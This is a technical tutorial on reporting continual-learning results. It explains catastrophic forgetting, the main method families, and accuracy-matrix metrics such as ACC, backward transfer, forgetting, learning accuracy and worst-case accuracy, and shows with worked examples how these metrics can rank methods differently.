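# How to Report Continual-Learning Results: Metrics, Hyperparameter Sensitivity, Seeds and Reference Points

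## How a continual-learning experiment works

Continual learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns from data that change over time and should gain new knowledge without losing what it already has. In most experiments, the experimenter divides the data into tasks, each with its own training and test sets, and trains the model on them one after another. During each task, the model has little or no access to data from the others. After the last one, the experimenter tests the model on all the tasks.

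### Why networks forget

Neural networks tend to lose performance on earlier tasks quickly and drastically when they learn new ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps that lower the loss, a measure of its error on the current training examples. During the second task, those examples come only from that task. If g is the gradient of the new task's loss and gₖ is the gradient of an old task's loss, a small step of size α against g changes the old loss by roughly −α(g·gₖ), so the old loss rises when the two gradients point in opposing directions. At the end of the first task, gₖ is close to zero, so the first few steps barely change the old loss. Once the parameters have left the old optimum, each further step in the same direction raises the old loss by more.

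In 1986, Hinton and colleagues guessed that the many small changes made to a network for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. But McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) trained simple networks on one set of data and then another, and found drastic forgetting of the first set after only a little training on the second. As van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, the same network can learn both tasks if the experimenter mixes their examples together, so the forgetting isn't caused by a lack of capacity.

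Freezing a network's parameters prevents forgetting, but the network then learns nothing new. This conflict between retaining old tasks (stability) and learning new ones (plasticity) is called the stability-plasticity trade-off, and the average score across tasks can hide it completely. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second. Its average is 50%, the same as that of a model that scores 100% on the first task but can't learn the second at all.

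The problem has become more pressing with language models. Developers now fine-tune them in successive rounds after the initial training, and Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning in Transition*, warn that each round risks eroding what earlier rounds established. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with about four billion parameters, on 100 small sets of questions and answers in turn, and repeated this for three collections of questions. Immediately after training on each set, the model answered an average of 96 to 98% of that set's questions correctly. After the hundredth set, it answered 1.2% of all the questions correctly, roughly what it would score if it remembered only the last set. The best combination of methods for reducing forgetting raised this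 to 34.9%. The model was tested on the same questions it had trained on, so these figures measure recall and not generalisation.

### Methods, and the two ends of the scale

Replay methods store some old examples in a replay buffer and mix them into later training. The buffer's size is the number of examples it holds. In experience replay, the simplest version, each training step adds a sample from the buffer to the batch of new examples, so the loss covers both. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which computes a gradient gₖ on the stored examples of each old task k. If g, the gradient on the new examples, has a negative dot product with any gₖ, GEM replaces g with the nearest vector that has a negative dot product with none of them. Other variants train a generative model to imitate the old data, which avoids storing examples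 but requires a good generative model.

A second approach penalises change instead of storing old data. Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) adds a term (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ)² to the loss, where θᵢ is a parameter, aᵢ its value after the previous task, Fᵢ an estimate of how much the old task depends on it, and λ the strength of the penalty. Parameters that mattered little can change freely. Fᵢ is hard to estimate well because the relationship between a network's parameters and its behaviour is complicated, so Learning without Forgetting penalises changes in outputs instead. It keeps a frozen copy of the old model, runs both models on the new task's inputs, and trains the new model to give similar outputs to the old one, a technique called distillation. Some methods combine the approaches. Dark Experience Replay, for instance, stores old examples along with the network's outputs for them.

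Architectural methods give each task its own parameters. Progressive networks add new modules for each task, while PackNet prunes the network after each task and reuses the freed weights for the next one. In the extreme case, every task gets a separate network, which makes forgetting impossible. However, either the model grows as tasks are added or each task gets a smaller share of a fixed number of parameters, and learning one task cannot improve performance on another if they share no parameters. Separate networks also require a way to choose which one to use for each test example.

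Researchers usually compare all these methods with two reference runs. Sequential fine-tuning, which trains on the tasks in turn with no protection against forgetting, is the lower reference point. Joint training, which trains on the data of all tasks together, is the upper one. It violates the constraints of continual learning because it needs all the data at once, but it shows roughly what the network could achieve without forgetting.

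### Three settings that share the same data

Results depend heavily on whether the model is told which task a test example belongs to. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings on this basis.

In task-incremental learning, the model always has the task's identity, just as someone who learns the piano and then the violin can see which instrument they are playing. In domain-incremental learning, the model does not have the task's identity, but the possible answers stay the same, as when a driver learns to handle sun and then snow. In class-incremental learning, each task adds new answers, and the model must choose among all the answers introduced so far. After learning cats and dogs, then cows and horses, it must tell a cat from a cow, although the two never appeared in the same task.

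One dataset can serve for all three. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and Split MNIST divides it into five tasks of two digits each. With 0 and 1 as one of the pairs, the task-incremental question is "0 or 1?", the domain-incremental question could be "even or odd?", and the class-incremental question is "which of the ten digits?". Van de Ven and colleagues ran the same methods in each setting and obtained these final accuracies, in percent, averaged over 20 runs:

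| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.32 | 60.13 | 19.89 |
| EWC | 99.06 | 63.03 | 20.64 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 99.60 | 71.18 | 21.89 |
| Experience replay, 100 stored examples per class | 98.98 | 93.75 | 88.79 |
| Separate networks | 99.57 | – | – |
| Joint training | 99.67 | 98.59 | 98.17 |

EWC's score falls from nearly perfect to nearly useless even though the images stay the same. The questions differ in difficulty (a blind guess is right half the time in the first two columns and a tenth of the time in the last), but the order of the methods also changes. Learning without Forgetting beats experience replay by a little in the first column and trails it by 67 points in the last. So a score from one setting is a poor guide to a score from another, and even a ranking may not carry over. When the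 task is known, 99% is also less impressive than it looks, because separate small networks reach 99.57% with no protection against forgetting, and EWC scores lower than that.

The class-incremental score of sequential fine-tuning, just under 20%, is about what a network would get if it recognised the last two digits it learned and assigned every image to one of them. This suggests a fault near the output, and work on language models supports that explanation. In *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on class-incremental text tasks, then froze everything except the final layer, which turns internal features into an answer, and retrained that layer alone. This closed 96 to 99% of the gap to joint training for methods based on replay or distillation, and about three quarters of it for sequential fine-tuning. The ordinary test does not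 include this retraining, so the figures measure how much performance was recoverable, but they show that a large measured drop need not mean the network has lost the underlying information.

### One pass or several

Experiments also differ in how often the model sees each example. In offline continual learning, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) define it in *LibContinual*, a task's whole training set is available at once, and the model usually makes several passes over it, called epochs. In online continual learning, the data arrive in small batches and the model sees each batch once. It may even forget a task's early batches while learning the later ones.

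More passes improve learning of the current task but create more opportunity to overwrite the old ones. Which effect is larger depends on the method. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained networks on 20 tasks made of MNIST digits rotated by different angles, with one pass and with five. Going from one pass to five lowered the final average accuracy of sequential fine-tuning from 0.53 to 0.43 but raised GEM's from 0.86 to 0.89. It also reversed the ranking of two other methods. A network with a separate input layer for each task scored 0.76 to EWC's 0.55 after one pass, but 0.59 to EWC's 0.61 after five.

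### One run, from the first task to the final row

The accuracy matrix R, introduced by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, records the results of a run. After training on each task, the experimenter tests the model on every task and adds the accuracies as a new row, so R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i. Their appendix contains the whole matrix for a small network fine-tuned sequentially on 20 scrambled versions of MNIST. Each version rearranges the pixels in its own fixed way and has 1,000 training images, which the network saw once.

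Before training starts, the experimenter chooses the order of the tasks and sets the seed, the number that determines a run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the shuffling of examples. Experiments differ in what the seed controls. In the Split MNIST comparison above, each new seed also assigned the digits to different tasks. Zhang and colleagues instead used a separate seed for the order of their 100 tasks and kept that order fixed across three training seeds. The spread across seeds therefore includes the effect of task order in the Split MNIST comparison but not in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

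The experimenter also sets the hyperparameters, which are chosen before training rather than learned from the data. Lee, Hellan and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning*, say that researchers most often tune the learning rate, which is the size of each gradient step, and the strength of any penalty. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tried seven learning rates between 0.001 and 1.0 and reported the best result for each method. For sequential fine-tuning, the best rate was 0.03 on scrambled digits, 0.003 on rotated digits and 1.0 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Using a single rate for all three would have made this baseline perform worse than it could on at least two of them.

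Sequential fine-tuning doesn't use a buffer of stored examples, but an experimenter using a replay method instead would have had to choose a buffer size. On CIFAR-100, for example, GEM's final average accuracy rose from 0.487 with 200 stored examples to 0.654 with 5,120.

With these things settled, the run begins. Here is the top left corner of the matrix, rounded to two places:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
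|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| After task 2 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| After task 3 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| After task 4 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
| After task 5 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The diagonal shows the accuracy on each task just after the network learned it, which here is always close to 0.78. Entries above the diagonal are for tasks the network has not yet learned, and they are near 0.10, the accuracy of guessing among ten digits. Forgetting appears as a drop in accuracy down a column. Accuracy on task 1 falls from 0.78 to 0.52 over the next three tasks, recovers to 0.63 when the network learns task 5, and is 0.45 after 19 tasks.

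The final row has 20 numbers, but a results table usually has space for only one or two, so the experimenter has to choose a summary. The mean of the final row is 0.602. The average change in accuracy on earlier tasks since the network learned them, called backward transfer, is −0.198. Neither number gives the accuracy on the worst task. The mean also depends on the length of the sequence. After task 19, the mean over the tasks learned so far was 0.567, so ending the experiment one task earlier would have lowered the reported mean by more than three percentage points. Measuring accuracy only between tasks also misses any brief drop while the network is learning a task.

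The last choice is which reference points to report with the score. On the rotated digits, sequential fine-tuning scored 0.53, which looks poor next to the 0.83 the same network reached after one pass through the shuffled data of all tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato treated such joint training as an upper bound, yet GEM scored 0.86 after its single pass. This is probably because GEM reused its stored examples at every step, while joint training used each image only once.

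## Average accuracy, forgetting and backward transfer

Nearly every score in a continual-learning paper is an average over part of the accuracy matrix R. Different scores use different entries, so two of them can rank the same methods in opposite orders. Below, K is the number of tasks and R(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to i.

### The mean of the final row

The most common score is final average accuracy:

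ACC = (1/K) Σⱼ R(K,j), for j = 1 to K

According to Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, most papers in 2017 reported only average accuracy (ACC). ACC is the accuracy a user would get from the finished model if questions from all tasks came up equally often. It doesn't measure performance before the end of training or show how accuracy varies across tasks.

In the 100-task language-model experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the best overall method had an ACC of 41.8% on a collection of questions about fictional entities. It scored 96.3% on the ten most recent tasks and 65.5% on the fifty most recent, which implies an average of about 18% on the first fifty. The overall average describes performance on both the new tasks and the old ones poorly.

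### Backward and forward transfer

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added two scores to ACC. Backward transfer is the average change on earlier tasks between the moment the model learned them and the end of training:

BWT = (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ [R(K,j) − R(j,j)], for j = 1 to K−1

Negative backward transfer (BWT) means forgetting. BWT leaves out the last task because no task comes after it. It uses only two entries per task, so it doesn't capture an accuracy that collapses halfway through the sequence and then recovers.

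Forward transfer measures how well the model does on a task it hasn't trained on yet:

FWT = (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ [R(j−1,j) − b(j)], for j = 2 to K

Here b(j) is the accuracy on task j before any training. For sequential fine-tuning on the scrambled digits, FWT was 0.009, practically zero, as expected for unrelated tasks. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020), which introduced Dark Experience Replay, points out that FWT makes little sense when each task has its own classes, because a network can't recognise a class it has never seen. FWT is more useful in domain-incremental learning.

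FWT also doesn't count any help that earlier tasks give once training on a new task starts, though many readers would expect it to. If earlier tasks only help the model learn the new one faster or better, FWT stays at zero. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* (2026) therefore adds the gain from training on each task, R(k,k) − R(k−1,k).

### Forgetting and intransigence

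Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, objected that BWT starts counting from the wrong place. A model's accuracy on an old task can rise after it has learned that task, and any later fall from this higher level is also a loss. Their forgetting measure therefore starts from the best earlier score:

F = (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ [maxᵢ R(i,j) − R(K,j)], for j = 1 to K−1 and i = 1 to K−1

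For example, a task's accuracy might be 0.7 just after it is learned, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after each of three more tasks. Its forgetting is then 0.3 if measured from the best score and 0.2 if measured from the just-learned score.

F can never be smaller than −BWT, because the maximum it uses includes the just-learned score. How much larger it is depends on the method. In the scrambled-digits run, accuracy on task 3 rose from 0.778 just after learning to 0.789 three tasks later, then fell to 0.494 after 19 tasks, so the two measures differ by only about 0.01 on this task. The gap should be larger for replay methods, which keep training on stored examples and can improve an old task they first learned badly. Measuring the drop from the best score then counts against them, even though the improvement was real. The highest of many noisy test results also tends to be partly luck, so F may rise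 as the sequence gets longer.

Chaudhry and colleagues also wanted to measure the opposite failure, in which a model keeps its old knowledge but can't take in anything new. They called this intransigence:

I(k) = a*(k) − R(k,k)

The term a*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained on the data of tasks 1 to k together. Lower intransigence is better, and a negative value means that the sequentially trained model did better on the new task than the reference did. A strong penalty on change should reduce forgetting and raise intransigence, and a weak one should do the reverse. Measuring intransigence takes extra compute because each task needs its own joint training run, and the result depends on how well those runs went.

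In class-incremental learning, these drops are hard to interpret. Accuracy on the first task would fall even if the network had lost nothing, because there are more classes to choose from. *Class-incremental learning* (2020), a survey and comparison of methods, therefore uses average accuracy as its main metric. The problem affects both BWT and F. It matters more when a forgetting score is read as an amount of lost knowledge than when methods are compared on the same sequence, since classification gets harder for all of them.

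### Learning accuracy, and how the scores fit together

Intransigence needs a reference model, but there is a cheaper way to check whether a method learned its tasks. Learning accuracy is the mean of the diagonal of R:

LA = (1/K) Σⱼ R(j,j), for j = 1 to K

If several methods share the same reference runs, their average intransigence is a constant minus LA, so both scores rank them in the same order. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) uses LA as its measure of plasticity. LA does not measure retention, and sequential fine-tuning often scores very well on it. LA can also hide a decline in the ability to learn, since a model that starts at 95% on new tasks and ends at 65% has the same LA as one that stays at 80%. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) looks for that decline by tracking average accuracy during training on each task separately.

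ACC, BWT and LA are not independent. Multiply BWT by K−1 to remove the average:

(K−1) × BWT = Σⱼ R(K,j) − Σⱼ R(j,j), for j = 1 to K−1

For the last task, the final score and the just-learned score are both R(K,K), so adding it to both sums changes nothing. The first sum is then K × ACC and the second is K × LA. Dividing by K and rearranging gives

ACC = LA + ((K−1)/K) × BWT

Any two of the three scores therefore determine the third. In the scrambled-digits run, ACC was 0.602 and BWT was −0.198 over 20 tasks, so LA was 0.602 + 0.95 × 0.198, or 0.79. If a paper reports only ACC and BWT, readers have to calculate LA themselves.

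The identity also shows that one extra point of LA adds a full point to ACC when BWT is held fixed. According to *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, ACC depends much more on retention than on learning the current task, because K−1 of the K tasks are old by the end. That is true of the last task taken alone, but the model must learn the earlier tasks before it can retain them.

Replacing −BWT with F turns the identity into an inequality, LA ≤ ACC + ((K−1)/K) × F. The two sides are equal only if no earlier task's accuracy rose above its just-learned value before the final test.

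### Low forgetting can mean little learning

A model can't forget what it never learned, so a method can improve its forgetting score by learning less. *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* describes an easy way to do this, which is to increase the weight of the penalty on change. The model then preserves its past knowledge but fails to learn the current task properly.

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's results include an example of this. After one pass over the rotated digits, EWC had an ACC of 0.55 and a BWT of −0.19. Separate networks, one per task and each with a twentieth of the hidden units, had an ACC of 0.56 and a BWT of zero. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend preferring the model with the larger BWT and FWT when two models have similar ACC. That rule favours the separate networks on BWT. But the identity gives an LA of about 0.73 for EWC and 0.56 for the separate networks, so the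 separate networks had learned the tasks much less well to begin with.

It also explains why extra passes over the data hurt sequential fine-tuning in the same experiment. Going from one pass to five raised LA from about 0.61 to 0.81 but lowered BWT from −0.08 to −0.40, a drop that outweighed the gain in LA.

The effect can also reverse a ranking. On the questions about fictional entities, Zhang and colleagues compared online EWC, which keeps one running penalty for all earlier tasks, with a combination of distillation and merged LoRA. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices instead of all its weights, and the merged version folds these into the model after each task and starts new ones. The results, in percent, are averages over three seeds:

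| Method | Just after learning | Forgetting, from the best score | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online EWC | 89.2 | 85.6 | 4.5 |
| Distillation with merged LoRA | 99.6 | 87.7 | 12.8 |

Online EWC has the better forgetting score but retains about a third as much. On another collection, made of random strings, it forgot 85.8 points and sequential fine-tuning forgot 97.4, yet both finished at 1.0%. Online EWC forgot less only because it had learned less, though its results on that collection varied a lot between seeds.

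One remedy is to divide each drop by the just-learned accuracy. *The Importance of Being Lazy* reports this relative forgetting alongside ordinary forgetting. A rough calculation from the averages in the table gives 96% for online EWC and 88% for the other method, which is the more sensible order. This is only a partial fix, because a model that learns each task to 10% accuracy and keeps all of it has zero relative forgetting.

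### Two methods with the same ACC

A small invented example brings the scores together. Two methods each learn three tasks, with these accuracies in percent:

| | A: task 1 | A: task 2 | A: task 3 | B: task 1 | B: task 2 | B: task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 96 | | | 74 | | |
| After task 2 | 70 | 96 | | 72 | 74 | |
| After task 3 | 54 | 66 | 96 | 71 | 71 | 74 |

Both final rows have a mean of 72. Method A learned each task to 96% and then lost 42 points on the first and 30 on the second, for a BWT of −36. Method B learned each task to only 74% and lost 3 points on each of the first two, for a BWT of −3. The identity gives 96 − (2/3) × 36 = 72 for A and 74 − (2/3) × 3 = 72 for B.

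Average accuracy clearly doesn't capture all of the performance here, although *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* calls it an exhaustive measure and for that reason leaves BWT and forgetting to an appendix. Someone who mostly needs the newest task would choose A, while someone who needs every task to work tolerably would choose B, whose worst-task accuracy is 71% against A's 54%. A's average also fell by 13 points and then 11 as tasks arrived, while B's fell by one point each time. If those trends continued, B would be ahead after a fourth task.

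### Averaging over the whole run

A model may have to work throughout its training and not only at the end. Rebuffi, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2016), in *iCaRL*, proposed testing it after each batch of new classes, on all the classes seen so far, and plotting the results as a curve. For readers who want a single number they suggested the mean of the curve, the average incremental accuracy:

AIA = (1/K) Σₜ Aₜ, for t = 1 to K

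When tasks are equal in size, Aₜ is the mean of the first t entries in row t of R. Method A's values are 96, 83 and 72, which give an AIA of 83.7. Method B's are 74, 73 and 72, which give 73.0. The methods tie on ACC, but A leads by almost 11 points on AIA, entirely because of its higher accuracy at the first two stages.

AIA gives early tasks more weight for two reasons. The first task appears in every Aₜ while the last appears only in A_K, and the early averages cover fewer tasks. Task j has a total weight of (1/K) × (1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/K). With three tasks, the weights are 61%, 28% and 11%. With ten, the first task has 29% of the weight and the last has 1%, whereas ACC gives each of them 10%. A method that learns its first task well and then gradually stops learning can therefore keep a fairly high AIA for a long time.

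The early stages are also easier in class-incremental learning, because there are fewer classes to choose from. Rebuffi and colleagues trained their method, iCaRL, which stores old examples and uses distillation, on CIFAR-100 in two batches of 50 classes. Its AIA was 68.6%, equal to the accuracy of the same network trained on all the data at once. But the AIA includes a first stage with only 50 classes and nothing to forget. If accuracy at that stage was above 68.6%, as it very probably was, iCaRL's final accuracy was lower than joint training's.

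When tasks differ in size, average accuracy depends on whether images or tasks are weighted equally. Rebuffi and colleagues measured accuracy over all the test images of the classes seen so far, which weights each image equally, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's ACC weights each task equally. Suppose the first task has 50 classes and five later tasks have 10 each, with the same number of test images per class, and the model ends with 80% on the first task and 40% on each of the others. The mean over tasks is 46.7%, and the mean over images is 60%. Weighting images equally favours a method that protects a large first task at the expense of later ones. Weighting tasks equally gives a class in a small task five times the weight of a class in the large one here. *Class-incremental learning* weights tasks by their number of classes when they differ in size. Either choice is defensible, but results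 from the two aren't comparable.

### Proposals for wider sets of metrics

Díaz-Rodríguez, Lomonaco and colleagues (2018) argued in *Don't forget, there is more than forgetting* that the field paid too much attention to forgetting and too little to memory and computation. They redefined accuracy as the mean of all entries on and below the diagonal of R, averaged backward transfer over every stage, and added scores for model growth, storage of old examples and computation. They combined these measures into one weighted score.

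Combining accuracy with measures such as storage and computation in a single score can hide large differences in accuracy. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues compared five strategies on CIFAR-100, split into ten tasks of ten classes. Sequential fine-tuning had the lowest accuracy, 0.38, and retraining on all the data so far had the highest, 0.72. With equal weights, their combined scores were 0.514 and 0.513, because sequential fine-tuning stores nothing and needs little computation. Sequential fine-tuning also had a higher combined score than EWC, which scored 0.489 despite an accuracy of 0.59. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treated the combined score as optional and tried other weights too. The separate scores are more useful, since a reader with plenty of storage can ignore the one for storage.

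A later proposal came from a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Five teams built learning systems for settings such as simulated driving and the game StarCraft II. In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) scored all the systems on five metrics: how well they maintained performance, forward transfer, backward transfer, and their final performance and learning speed relative to a system trained on one task alone. They found no agreed standard for comparing systems across such different settings, and their attempt to measure recovery after a drop in performance failed.

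One team used the metrics to choose between two ways of recognising household objects. The first barely forgot, with a maintenance score of −0.4 (zero means no change), and learned 1.6 times as efficiently as the single-task system. The second had a maintenance score of −20.8, but it learned 3.4 times as efficiently as the single-task system and had higher relative performance (2.4 against 1.9). The team chose the first because it was more stable, though another team might reasonably have chosen the second.

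### One name, several formulas

These proposals also left the field with several meanings for the same words. Baker and colleagues compute backward transfer as a ratio, so that 1 means no change. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), which tests models on images that change over time, computes it as the plain mean of the entries below the diagonal, without subtracting the just-learned scores. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) uses the version averaged over every stage, and defines forgetting as the drop on the first task alone. Here are the results of some of these formulas for methods A and B:

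| Formula | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Backward transfer, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato | −36.0 | −3.0 |
| Backward transfer, averaged over every stage | −32.7 | −2.7 |
| Backward transfer, mean of entries below the diagonal | 63.3 | 71.3 |
| Forgetting, first task only | 42.0 | 3.0 |
| Forgetting, from the best earlier score | 36.0 | 3.0 |

All five favour B, but a reader who mistook 63.3 for standard backward transfer (BWT) would conclude that A had greatly improved on its old tasks.

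A paper's citation for forgetting doesn't reliably show which formula it used. *Continual Learning of Natural Language Processing Tasks* (2022), a survey, credits its forgetting rate to Chaudhry and colleagues but gives the version that measures the drop from each task's score just after it was learned. This is BWT with the sign reversed, but the survey lists BWT as a separate metric, so a paper that followed it and reported both would give the same number twice with opposite signs.

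### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers mostly report different combinations of scores that date from 2016 to 2018. *LoRA-Based Continual Learning with Constraints on Critical Parameter Changes* (2025) reports ACC and forgetting measured from the best score. *Scalable Class-Incremental Learning Based on Parametric Neural Collapse* (2025) uses AIA as its primary metric, and *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions* (2025) reports ACC, AIA, forgetting and intransigence. *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models* reports ACC, BWT, FWT and LA.

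The choice of metric sometimes depends on which one earlier papers used. *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) uses ACC in one set of comparisons and AIA in another, to match the papers whose methods it compares against. This keeps the comparisons within each table fair, but ACC values in one table can't be compared with AIA values in another.

For their 100-task experiment, Zhang and colleagues report three scores, which they call Final, Diag and Forget. Final is ACC and Diag is LA. Forget is the average drop from the best score, but unlike Chaudhry and colleagues' formula, it includes the final stage in the maximum, so a task that ends at its highest accuracy has zero forgetting rather than negative forgetting. Reporting Diag helps explain the Final scores. Diag is above 99% for most of the combinations they tested, so differences in Final between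 those combinations must come almost entirely from forgetting. Online EWC's Diag is much lower, at 89.2%.

They also plot the full accuracy matrices and derive a half-life from them. They average the accuracy on all tasks learned exactly a tasks earlier, and the half-life is the smallest a at which this average falls below half its starting value. The half-life was one or two tasks for sequential fine-tuning, depending on the collection, and 19, 32 and 44 tasks for the method with the highest final accuracy on each collection.

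## Minimum accuracy across tasks and during training

The averages in the previous section can look acceptable even when a model fails on one task, or fails on every old task for a short time during training. Researchers use minimum accuracies to find such failures. The minimum over tasks and the minimum over time are easy to confuse, but a method can do well on one and badly on the other.

### The worst task and the worst moment

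Worst-task accuracy is the lowest entry in the final row of the accuracy matrix R:

worst-task accuracy = minⱼ R(K,j), for j = 1 to K

It describes only the finished model. To measure the worst moments of a training run, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, introduced min-ACC. Let A(j,n) be the accuracy on task j after n updates of the network's parameters, counted from the start of the run, and let e(j) be the value of n when training on task j ends. For each earlier task, min-ACC takes the lowest accuracy at any test after that point, and then averages these lows over the tasks:

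min-ACC = (1/(K−1)) Σⱼ minₙ A(j,n), for j = 1 to K−1 and e(j) < n ≤ e(K)

Min-ACC averages the minimum accuracies of the old tasks, so the lowest accuracy on a single task can be far below it. Tasks can also reach their minima at different times, in which case the model never had all of these low accuracies at once.

Worst-case accuracy (WC-ACC) adds the current task:

WC-ACC = (1/K) A(K,e(K)) + (1 − 1/K) × min-ACC

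After task 5 of the scrambled-digits run, the accuracies on tasks 1 to 5 were 0.63, 0.73, 0.77, 0.77 and 0.78, so ACC was 0.74 and worst-task accuracy was 0.63. The lowest accuracies on the first four tasks since the network learned them were 0.52, 0.64, 0.76 and 0.77, which gives a min-ACC of 0.67 (their mean) and a WC-ACC of 0.69. Accuracy on task 1 had fallen to 0.52 after task 4 and then recovered to 0.63, so the final accuracies don't show the drop.

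WC-ACC can't exceed ACC if both are computed on the same test data, because each minimum includes the accuracy at the end of training. De Lange and colleagues computed ACC on the full test sets but WC-ACC on random subsets of 1,000 examples per task. For sequential fine-tuning on Split MNIST, their WC-ACC was higher than their ACC, at 19.7% versus 19.5%.

Unlike forgetting, which measures a drop in performance, min-ACC and WC-ACC measure its level, so a method can't improve them by learning less. This distinction helped Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues (2026), in *ARROW*, to interpret an agent trained on six Atari games in turn. The agent forgot little, but only because it never played the games competently. They recommend reading forgetting alongside ACC and WC-ACC.

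### Testing after every update

De Lange and colleagues tested experience replay on Split-MiniImagenet, a class-incremental benchmark that divides 100 classes of small photographs into 20 tasks. The network made ten passes over each task, or about 200 updates, and the replay buffer held 10,000 examples. To study replay at its best, they chose the learning rate and the weight on old examples that gave the highest ACC. They then trained the network with five seeds, which set its starting weights, and tested it after every update.

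ACC was 32.9%, but WC-ACC was 4.1% and min-ACC was 0.5%. The formulas imply that accuracy on the last task was about 72%, which accounts for 3.6 of the 4.1 points of WC-ACC. They also imply that final accuracy on the 19 older tasks averaged about 31%. So accuracy on nearly every older task fell almost to zero at some point, and many of these tasks then recovered much of their accuracy.

Less frequent tests miss much of this. De Lange and colleagues repeated the measurement at different intervals on four benchmarks and obtained these values of min-ACC, in percent:

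| Updates between tests | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR-10 | Split-MiniImagenet | Mini-DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 91.3 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 16.5 |

Training on one task took between 200 and 500 updates, so an interval of 1,000 updates between tests is longer than a task on all four benchmarks. On Split MNIST, testing every 100 updates instead of every update raises min-ACC by 18 points without any change to the model. With few tests, the result also depends on when they occur. On Split CIFAR-10, testing every 100 updates missed a drop to zero accuracy on task 4 in two of the five seeds. A min-ACC value is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the interval between tests.

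The temporary drop in accuracy can grow much faster than the final drop. In another experiment, De Lange and colleagues trained a network on three tasks of rotated digits and varied the angle between consecutive tasks. Increasing the angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered ACC by 6.6 points and min-ACC by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%.

They also propose windowed forgetting, the largest drop in accuracy within a fixed number of consecutive tests, averaged over tasks. It doesn't need task boundaries, so it also works on data that change gradually. After a single pass over Split MNIST, the largest drop within ten tests was nearly 40 points, while ordinary forgetting was 5. The window is measured in tests, not updates, so ten tests cover ten times as much training if the experimenter tests every ten updates instead of after each one.

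### The stability gap

De Lange and colleagues use the term "stability gap" for a sharp, temporary drop in accuracy on old tasks when training on a new one begins. They attribute this drop to an imbalance in gradient size. When a new task begins under experience replay, the gradient on the stored examples is close to zero because the network already fits them well, while the new task's gradient is large. The first updates therefore follow the new task's gradient almost entirely and raise the loss on old tasks. As that loss rises, so does its gradient, and the network starts to relearn the old tasks. On this account, replay both protects old knowledge and restores some that was lost.

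Penalties on change have the same weakness. The gradient of the EWC penalty for parameter θᵢ is λFᵢ(θᵢ − aᵢ), which is zero before the first update because θᵢ still equals aᵢ. In Learning without Forgetting, the old and new models produce the same outputs at that moment, so distillation has no effect yet. De Lange and colleagues found a stability gap with both methods.

The explanation fits GEM less well. On Split MNIST, GEM had a larger gap than experience replay, although it might be expected to avoid the drop because it constrains the direction of each update even when the old gradient is small. De Lange and colleagues found that GEM's correction was close to zero for a few updates early in some tasks, but they left the question open.

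A larger replay buffer doesn't remove the gap. In *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023) trained a network on five tasks in turn and gave it all the data from every task so far. Accuracy on the first task still fell sharply when a new task began, so the gap can't be due only to a poor sample of old data. Hess et al. argue that researchers should also change the path training takes from the old solution to the new one. Earlier studies had found straight lines between such solutions along which the loss on old tasks stays low, so a better path should often exist.

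Evidence from reinforcement learning supports this only in part. Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to balance a pole under three different encodings of the same observations. They tested four algorithms with 50 seeds each, and the agents kept full access to the earlier tasks. With all four algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one task change. For two of them, networks on the straight line between the solutions before and after a task change performed about as well as the solutions themselves, although training had passed through much worse networks. For the other two, performance also dropped along the line. A curved path might still avoid the drop, but Pusch et al. didn't look for one.

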